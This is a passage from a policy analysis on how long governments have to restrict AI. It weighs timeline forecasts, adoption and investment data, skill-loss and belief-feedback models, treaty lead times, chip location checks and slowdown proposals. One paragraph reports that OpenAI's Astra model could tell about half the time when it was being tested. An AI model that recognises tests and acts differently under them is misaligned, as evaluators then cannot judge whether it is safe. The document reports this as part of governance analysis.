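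*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows how closely forecasters move together. During 2025, Todd was the only forecaster in its collection to move a date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast made it earlier. This could be because they all saw the same new models or because they imitated one another, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

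Some of the evidence is also private. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) recounts that when Patel asked the Anthropic employee what the nine-month forecast was based on, the employee would say only that he had inside information. Outsiders can reasonably give such a claim some weight, but they cannot check how much it deserves.

The surveys include few views from China. A professor there told Field and colleagues that people on Chinese social media regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from applications. If Chinese officials think the same, they may see less reason for an early treaty, regardless of when one is actually needed.

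### What the disagreement means for a governance window

Averaging the forecasters' medians gives a misleading deadline. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A government that trusted both equally might aim to have its measures ready by the midpoint, 2033. But they give an intelligence explosion before 2029 an average probability of at least 35%, so the government would be accepting a more than one in three chance of being over four years late. It should instead average the forecasters' probabilities for each year.

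A plan has to allow for both early and late dates. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. A government that spent everything on emergency measures for 2027 could reach 2030 without the inspectors or the treaty it would have had time to prepare.

A late forecast for superintelligence also doesn't show that a particular measure will stay available. Suppose Erdil's median is right and full automation arrives in 2040, but the largest developers can already train a model with a dangerous hacking or biological capability in 2027. If training it takes 1,000 times the compute an unmonitored actor has, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by only a factor of 3 each year, a compute threshold stops keeping the capability from that actor after 6.3 years, in 2033. If someone publishes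 such a model, the threshold fails sooner. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect wouldn't prevent this, because one determined group could misuse the capability before most businesses have learned to use it.

For inexpensive measures, the dispute over dates matters less than it appears to. In the earlier example with invented costs, tracking chips was worthwhile if the yearly chance of losing the option of restraint exceeded 0.1%, and a ban on advanced training was worthwhile if it exceeded 10%. If an intelligence explosion would end the option, Erdil's forecast implies a chance of about 10% a year and Kokotajlo's implies more than 28%. Both are far above the threshold for tracking chips. Erdil's is about at the threshold for a ban, and he thinks it is too early to pause.

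## Deployment data and society's dependence on AI

A government can also lose the option to restrict AI without any breakthrough in the technology. As more people use AI and more savings and jobs depend on it, a law restricting it would hurt more people, until no politician is willing to propose one. Barnett includes this among the political pathways and rates it "difficult" to reverse.

### Dependence on today's models and on better ones

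The harm from a restriction depends on what it takes away. A clinic that has replaced its typists with an AI model would struggle if a law required the model to be shut down. A law that banned new training but let finished models keep running would not affect the clinic's work, but it would hurt an investor who had financed a data centre hoping that next year's models would be far more useful.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models, so it threatens investors more than users. Once a dangerous model exists, restrictions have to cover existing models too, which harms users directly. Growing use of AI is therefore a bigger obstacle to late restrictions than to early ones.

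### How many people and businesses use AI

Alphabet says its Gemini assistant has reached a billion users, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, a report on the company's third-quarter results for 2026. A user count doesn't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe from someone whose business would stop without the service. It also leaves out whether they could switch to a rival or go back to a search engine, so it cannot show that people depend on AI. Alphabet's models process almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. The token count is a better measure of the amount of use, though it also rises when models write longer answers.

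Estimates of business adoption of AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the survey's results for all businesses, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks them down by business size. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents an index that the company Ramp calculates from corporate spending. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* summarises a US Chamber of Commerce report, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

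| Businesses covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| All US businesses (Census Bureau) | 24.6% |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees (Census Bureau) | 40.7% |
| US businesses in Ramp's index | More than 50% |
| US small businesses (Chamber of Commerce) | 66% |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Small businesses from a Goldman Sachs training programme | 86% |

The Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks, which lowers its figures. Ramp counts businesses that pay for AI, so it misses those that use only free tools or AI features inside other software. Goldman Sachs surveyed people who had chosen to attend its programme, who may be unusually keen on new methods.

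Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. The figure for large businesses went from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, but because the two figures come from different questions, they don't show that adoption more than doubled in five months. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again and now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

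Most of this use is still shallow. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Employees may rely on AI more than their managers do. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data showing that about 55% of workers use AI on the job, and that roughly a third of those workers say it saves them one to two hours.

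The Chamber of Commerce came closest to asking about dependence. Among small businesses that use AI, 78% said that limiting access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. But the Chamber lobbies for business, and a firm that would grow more slowly without AI can still operate. The answers are also about access to AI in general, so they don't show how many firms would mind if the models they already use stopped improving.

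### Revenue and investment

Revenue is a better guide to dependence on AI than user numbers, because it shows what customers will pay. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, roughly 0.1% of world output. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, though that includes ordinary storage and computing. But these customers are paying for models that already exist, which they could keep using under a ban on new training.

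Investment depends much more on continued progress. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion, about seven times the annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the third quarter the four spent 84% more than a year earlier. TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. All these figures include some spending unrelated to AI.

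The money also comes from a growing group of people. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects the four largest cloud companies to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. The companies would have to take that third from reserves or raise it from lenders and shareholders, who would then also lose from a ban on training. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October after missing its forecasts. If a ban caused several such falls, the government would have to answer to people whose pension funds hold the shares.

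Data centres would still be used under a ban, however. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. The five leading developers used about 38% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, partly to serve customers. Most existing chips could therefore stay in their current use, and companies that had planned for much more demand would lose the most.

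Investment has grown well ahead of business use, so resistance from investors will probably become a serious obstacle to governance before dependence among users does. Forecasters have predicted investment growth poorly. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts have raised their estimates of five companies' capital spending in the 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183%, compared with 33% for a typical year in the past decade. Spending could also collapse. The financial historian John Turner uses the term "useful bubble" for a boom that ruins investors but leaves society with railways or data networks. An AI crash of this kind would weaken the industry's political influence but leave the chips in place.

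### A model of lost skills

People who delegate their work to AI may forget how to do it, and restricting AI would then do more harm than it would today. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modeled this with two variables. H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI.

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = D(1 − D)(γ(K − H) + δD)

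In the first equation, people learn at a speed set by α and forget at a speed set by β. They learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them learn even when they have no skill left. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability K exceeds their own and when others delegate. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

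Recovery from near zero starts very slowly because there is little skill to build on. With α at its standard value of 0.05 and no delegation, capability rises by about 0.013 per time step when it is 0.5, but only 0.0005 when it is zero.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who start with a capability of about 0.8. After 200 steps, average capability was still above 0.8 if K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. They then kept K at 0.90 and required the simulated people to do some tasks without AI.

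| Share of tasks free of AI | Final capability | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None required (baseline) | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

People get some practice even in the baseline, because AI fails in 5% of the steps. Keeping 20% of tasks free of AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline, but people still lose more than 60% of the capability they started with. Keeping average capability above 0.5 requires 40% of tasks to be free of AI.

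The claim that the loss is irreversible is weaker than Park and colleagues suggest. They give a recovery time of up to 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another. Solving the first equation gives about 92 steps for capability to rise from zero to 0.5 if nobody delegates. The figure of 2,000 comes from treating the slow initial pace as permanent, although learning speeds up as skill returns. By comparison, at the standard forgetting rate of 0.03, full delegation takes about 150 steps to reduce capability from 1 to 0.01. People in this model fail to recover their skills mainly because of the second equation, which has them keep delegating as long as AI is better than they are, so they never get the practice. They would regain the skills if a government could persuade or force them to practise.

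Only part of the model comes from data. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate separately to four results, including a 17% drop in the exam scores of students who had practised with GPT-4 and a 21% drop in how often doctors found bowel growths after 12 weeks with AI. Each rate is based on a single observation, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They also fitted the model to 102 school mathematics results from 15 countries, using internet access in place of delegation. The fit is good, but many other things affect school results.

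Park and colleagues assume the form of the equations, the strength of social pressure and the 70% share of tasks that AI can do. The sudden collapse near K = 0.85 follows from these assumptions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might become unable to take back control because they have lost skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader way this could happen, without a sudden takeover or a single dangerous model. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create, so they can't ignore them for long.

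AI could remove the second reason by doing the work more cheaply. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for its administration and defence, would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less once the state no longer needs voters' labour. The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws, and those laws could help them replace more workers. Eventually, people might be unable to get even what they need to live.

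If this is right, it could become too late to restrict AI while parliaments still have full legal power to do so. In employment, however, the process has hardly begun. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%. At the executives' rate, AI would take about 45 years to replace a tenth of the workforce, though more capable AI could do so much faster.

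*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A ban on new training would interrupt that progress, but businesses could still replace people with existing models for years, so the ban would slow the replacement without necessarily ending it.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

Public support for a restriction could also change because AI affects what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a feedback loop in which developers train a model on people's opinions and the model repeats these opinions to its users. Users treat the model as an independent source and become more confident, although they are partly hearing their own views again. Developers then train the next model on what these more confident users write.

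In the mathematical version, one model talks to N − 1 users. The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. The group becomes permanently convinced of something false if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They also note that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the model likewise gave each user less weight as the number of users grew, with the weights summing to 1, the condition would hold only if users trusted the model more than themselves.

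They tested the idea in a simulation where 100 artificial people repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four topics from an online debating forum. Opinions converged on an extreme position every time, but the artificial people never received new evidence that might have corrected them.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

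The authors call this evidence preliminary and are not sure why variety fell after updates. They also measured what people talk about, and people can discuss fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. Even if beliefs do converge, the study does not show whether people would become more or less willing to restrict AI.

### How dependence can help restriction

Using a technology doesn't necessarily make people like it. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 50% in 2025, although the share who had tried ChatGPT had roughly doubled since 2023. These polls don't show that use causes opposition, and worried voters may still care more about other issues.

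A visible disaster can quickly change priorities, even in a society that depends on the technology involved. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. Within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it had permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. It had other power stations to fall back on and a decades-old anti-nuclear movement. A society that wants to be similarly free to give up AI would have to keep people who can do the work without it, which is a good argument for the practice requirements that Park and colleagues propose.

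Wider use makes such political openings more likely, because more people see the failures and have reason to complain. Businesses that use AI may also want some regulation. Six in ten small businesses told the Chamber of Commerce they worried about the cost of differing state laws on privacy and AI, so some might welcome a single national law, though probably a mild one.

Slow adoption also leaves time to correct mistakes, as people who see AI as a normal technology expect. The low figures for hours of use and full integration support their view for now. Most firms could still give up AI with little disruption. But slow adoption among users does not slow investment or delay the training of a dangerous model.

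### From deployment data to a date

None of these sources uses deployment data to calculate when choices about AI governance become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues list things to measure but don't say what level would be dangerous. They quote researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate for the years 2030 to 2040, which is not based on usage data. Park and colleagues come closest, with a threshold of K = 0.85. They calculate K from test scores and find that GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a less favourable estimate of its bar exam result. Taken literally, the 0.86 figure means the danger point passed before most businesses used AI. But test scores don't measure how much people delegate to AI, and the model's time steps have no fixed length in years.

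Extrapolating adoption is easy but not very informative. According to the Census Bureau, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It would reach half in late 2029 if it kept rising in a straight line, or around the end of 2028 if it followed a typical S-shaped curve. Neither date is a deadline, because nothing in particular happens when half of businesses use AI.

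A useful estimate would compare the cost of a restriction with the cost that the public is willing to bear. If the first grows by a factor of g each year and the second stays the same, then

years left = ln(tolerated cost / present cost) / ln g

Suppose that a ban on new training would cost 0.2% of national income today, and that voters would accept up to 2%. The window for imposing a ban would last 3.3 years if the cost doubled every year and 2.1 years if it tripled. If an accident then made voters willing to accept 4%, the window would last a year longer if the cost was doubling. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

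Researchers could start by recording what happens to companies during AI outages, which would show the cost of losing existing models. They could estimate the cost of halting progress by comparing firms that stayed with last year's model with similar firms that upgraded. The cost people would tolerate is harder to measure, because polls would have to ask them how much income they would give up for a restriction, and their answers could change suddenly after an accident.

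## How long governance takes, set against the forecasts

Even when voters accept the drawbacks of a restriction, a government needs time to write it, pass it and make it work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In only four years, by contrast, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

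### Laws and treaties

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and it came into force in August 2024, but the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, six years and eight months after the first draft.

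Lawmakers can act faster when they add a rule to a bill already in progress. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act contained no compute threshold. Negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, developers' duties began 20 months later, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year after that. If algorithms improved 3× a year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP fell about 19-fold between the agreement and the first possible fine, to roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10× a year, it fell more than 400-fold.

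California was quicker. Its AI transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, a year after a state senator introduced it. But the law mostly requires leading developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so nobody had to build equipment or train inspectors first. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

Treaties with inspections usually take much longer.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force |
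|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never |
| New START, the successor to START I | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |

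Some of those years passed without serious negotiation. The INF talks broke off in late 1983 and resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The treaty entered into force a little over three years later, and inspectors began visiting missile bases the following month. New START took less than two years because both sides had spent 15 years inspecting each other under START I, and an AI treaty would have no such predecessor. The table leaves out talks that never produced a treaty, which makes agreement look easier than it is.

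### Chips that report their location

Some measures need equipment as well as a law. Barnett wants new AI chips to work only if inspectors can verify where they are. One way to check is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known site. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software to locate its chips, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

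Governments could therefore begin with software, at least for owners who cooperate. The version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 would require location checks on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the act among three bills that Amodei supports.

Smugglers would not install the software, so a tamper-resistant check probably has to be part of the chip. Suppose it takes two years to design such chips and start producing them, and the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6× a year. If nobody retired any old chips, the new ones would make up 62% of total computing power a year after they went on sale and 90% after 2.4 years, which is 4.4 years after the decision to act. If growth slowed to 1.5× a year, reaching 90% would take 7.7 years from the decision.

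Even 90% could be too little, because the old chips would still exist. The world will have about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. After two more years of growth at 2.6× a year, it would have 350 million without the check. A government that wants strict control of computing power before 2030 therefore has to find and register the chips people already own, whatever it requires of new ones.

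### A forecast of the time to a treaty

In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest forecast how long the United States, its allies and China would need to negotiate limits on advanced AI. He expected an agreement to take about four years from a "risk awareness moment", when the relevant officials become so worried about extreme risks that extreme measures are possible.

A forum study from the same year used Guest's figure to estimate a chance of 40% or more that such an agreement could come before it stopped being useful. Its author thought it 44% likely that American policy elites had already reached the moment of alarm and 57% likely that Chinese ones had. If they had not, the author gave a 60% chance that it would come by 2026. The study allowed four years for negotiation, perhaps six months for the agreement to come into force, and 6 to 12 months for inspections to work. It compared the result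 with a review of forecasts in which the median date for transformative AI was 2045.

Separating these steps is useful because counting from the first draft of a law leaves out the years when nobody in power wanted one. But the 40% does not follow from the steps. The agreement needs both countries, while the study at one point requires alarm in only one of them. If alarm in one country were independent of alarm in the other, there would be a 25% chance that both were already alarmed and a 76% chance that at least one was.

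The four-year estimate also comes from one person's judgement. The study's author would have guessed one to two years but deferred to Guest, who had done more research. Guest's figure is close to the three years the INF Treaty took after Gorbachev came to power, so it is a reasonable guess for countries that have already decided to negotiate.

The study is less convincing when it argues that inspections can start quickly. It cites organisations that governments set up in the same year they signed the nuclear test ban and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights. But the test ban never came into force, and Open Skies took almost ten years to do so. The study's closing date, the arrival of transformative AI, is also doubtful because its author accepts that an agreement could become infeasible earlier.

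If autumn 2026 was the moment of alarm, the study's steps would lead to working inspections between autumn 2031 and spring 2032. But autumn 2026 may not have been that moment. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, President Trump called the whole matter a conspiracy in the week that Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In the same month, though, the White House moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

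### The forecasts against the calendar

Halstead's forecast from August 2026 is useful for comparison because it covers several dates. In the update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which Halstead thought too confident. For a government that starts work in December 2026, the chance of being late is as follows.

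| Lead time | In force | Chance that the Automated Coder comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | December 2027 | About 30% |
| 2 years | December 2028 | About 50% |
| 3 years | December 2029 | About 60% |
| 4 years | December 2030 | 60 to 80%, probably near 64% |
| 8 years | December 2034 | About 80% |

The figures for one and four years assume that the probability rises in a straight line between the dates Halstead gave.

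A law that takes as long to pass as the AI Act did would therefore probably arrive after the milestone. The choice of forecaster matters more than an extra year of negotiation. With a three-year lead time, Lifland's August forecast gives a 50% chance that the law would be late, and Kokotajlo's gives just under 90%.

The Automated Coder milestone is a stand-in for the date a window closes, which could be earlier or later. If the window closes a year before the milestone, the chance that a measure that takes three years will be late rises from 60% to about 64%. If it stays open for a year after the milestone, the chance falls to 50%, and if it stays open for two years, to about 30%.

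These figures are probably too hopeful now. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Halstead, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. If they are right, a measure that needs 13 months from December 2026 is more likely than not to be late, and one that needs three years will almost certainly be late unless something slows AI down.

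Few people outside this group are so confident. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly agree that the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

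### Why a six-week delay might buy only days

A government that can't shorten its lead time enough could still act in time if AI development slowed. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

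Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because only one training run is delayed by that long. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the run can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. The main loss is that they work for six more weeks without the new model's help. If that model would make their research 6% faster, an invented figure, they would lose the equivalent of about two and a half days.

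Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that small, so the delay could hurt Anthropic a lot while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that the products Anthropic was about to sell arrived on schedule.

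Competition keeps voluntary delays short. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

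### Waiting periods

Amodei also wants a law that would stop companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, with exemptions for alignment and security work.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
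| 14-day wait throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period causes more delay than postponing a single training run because it applies to each new model, which is probably why the delay is longer for the later milestone. The second row generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that took a year to pass might miss the period in which it would help most.

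Two months is very short compared with the time a treaty takes. In Halstead's August forecast, delaying the Automated Coder by two months would reduce the chance of a three-year measure being late from 60% to about 58%. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed wait would provide a few months of that time, unless the agency extended it considerably or other rules added to it.

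### Slowing the whole American industry

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees signed in July, asks governments to prepare for a slowdown but does not call for an immediate one. It states that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, and according to Mowshowitz, the company endorsed it.

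A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the American government could start a slowdown immediately with little set-up, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. The post describes four options.

1. The government temporarily bans work that makes frontier models more capable. Companies could comply by using all their computing power to serve customers.
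2. Companies have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
3. Companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum.

The second option leaves 5% of compute for making models more capable. Progress would slow less than proportionally, because researchers can choose the most useful experiments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of research as rising with the square root of the compute it uses. Cutting research from 50% of a company's compute to 5% would then reduce the pace to about a third of its original level. If the published safety research also helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, the pace would fall only to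 45% of that level.

Auditors could check the first three options by looking at how companies use their chips and models. The fourth is much harder to check, because assessors would have to agree on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The project's worked example allows each of three companies a risk of about 1% a month, for a combined risk of roughly 40% over a year and a half, compared with 75% if nobody slows down. Both totals are illustrative, but they reflect the project's view of how much risk the United States might have to accept if it acted alone while trying to stay ahead of China.

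### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project prefers an international agreement. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists the first steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, the world temporarily stops training new models, and a long negotiation follows. During the pause, inspectors would probably allow chips to be used only for running finished models.

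Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario is also meant to make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. In it, economic growth roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would stop much more and last until someone can develop superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking sensitive information during inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Supporters of Plan A expect a complete pause to collapse within a few years or decades, possibly leaving countries to resume the race in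 a worse political situation. They also object that a longer pause would give a secret project more time to succeed.

That second objection also applies to Plan A, which lasts for a decade or more. To address it, Plan A lets AI advance slowly, so that a cheater would have further to go to catch up. Whether this works depends on how quickly inspectors notice the cheating, as in Gan's model of an agreement between two rivals.

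Semafor's *View* describes the plan as something of a fairy tale, in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. It adds that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. The criticism of the politics is fair, but the history of arms control partly answers it. The INF talks looked hopeless in 1984, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty three years later.

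A more immediate difficulty is that the scenario assumes superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the project's November forecasts imply an earlier date, so there may no longer be time for a plan that begins with lengthy talks. Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

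Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would need China's cooperation. Their disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. Domestic rules might allow enough time if alignment needs only a year or two of extra work, but ten years would require an international agreement.

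### The case against acting on early estimates

The forecasts could be wrong. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved by years in both directions since late 2025, and its November update depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam urges forecasters to rely on records of real work now that companies have begun to publish them.

A badly designed rule can also be hard to remove. The Centre for Future Generations worries that the AI Act came too early and may commit European institutions to a path that does not match how AI develops. Many of the risks in the Centre's scenarios, including military uses and concentrated power, fall outside the Act.

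American legislation could have a similar problem. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress from different parties introduced in July 2026. The bill would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems, but it would permanently stop states from passing their own rules on the subject. A single official in the Commerce Department would handle enforcement, and nobody else could do it if that official had no interest in the job.

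Even specialists change their minds within months. In August the AI Futures Project called risk limits its best guess at the ideal form of regulation, while warning that they would be hard to run well. By December, when a detailed law based on that advice would probably still have been in committee, it was arguing that such rules were the wrong way to slow AI at present.

Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Bostrom argues that sound policy has to weigh a technology's potential benefits as well as its risks. The amount of harm depends on what is paused. If only the training of new models were paused, people could still use today's models in medicine, which Rodriguez thinks society has barely begun to do. The pause would hold up only the discoveries that require better models.

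Finally, governments may refuse to act. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on a treaty next year, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because politics can change faster than inspectors can build a monitoring system. In *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August the Hugging Face break-in was not yet a big political issue. By September, worries about AI safety had merged with wider public anger about data centres.

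Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies adopt rough safety commitments, see what goes wrong and revise them often, because waiting for a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. Governments would encourage this instead of setting the details in law. This is a sensible way to learn from small failures, but it gives much less protection against a first failure that nobody can reverse.

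### When waiting is worth more than acting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how to regulate a technology whose dangers become clear only with time. Their hypothetical technology makes many industries more productive but might be open to disastrous misuse. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted it can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely. According to Gan's summary, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

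As a simplified example, suppose there is a 20% chance that disastrous misuse is possible and that, if it is, it has a 50% chance of happening each year.

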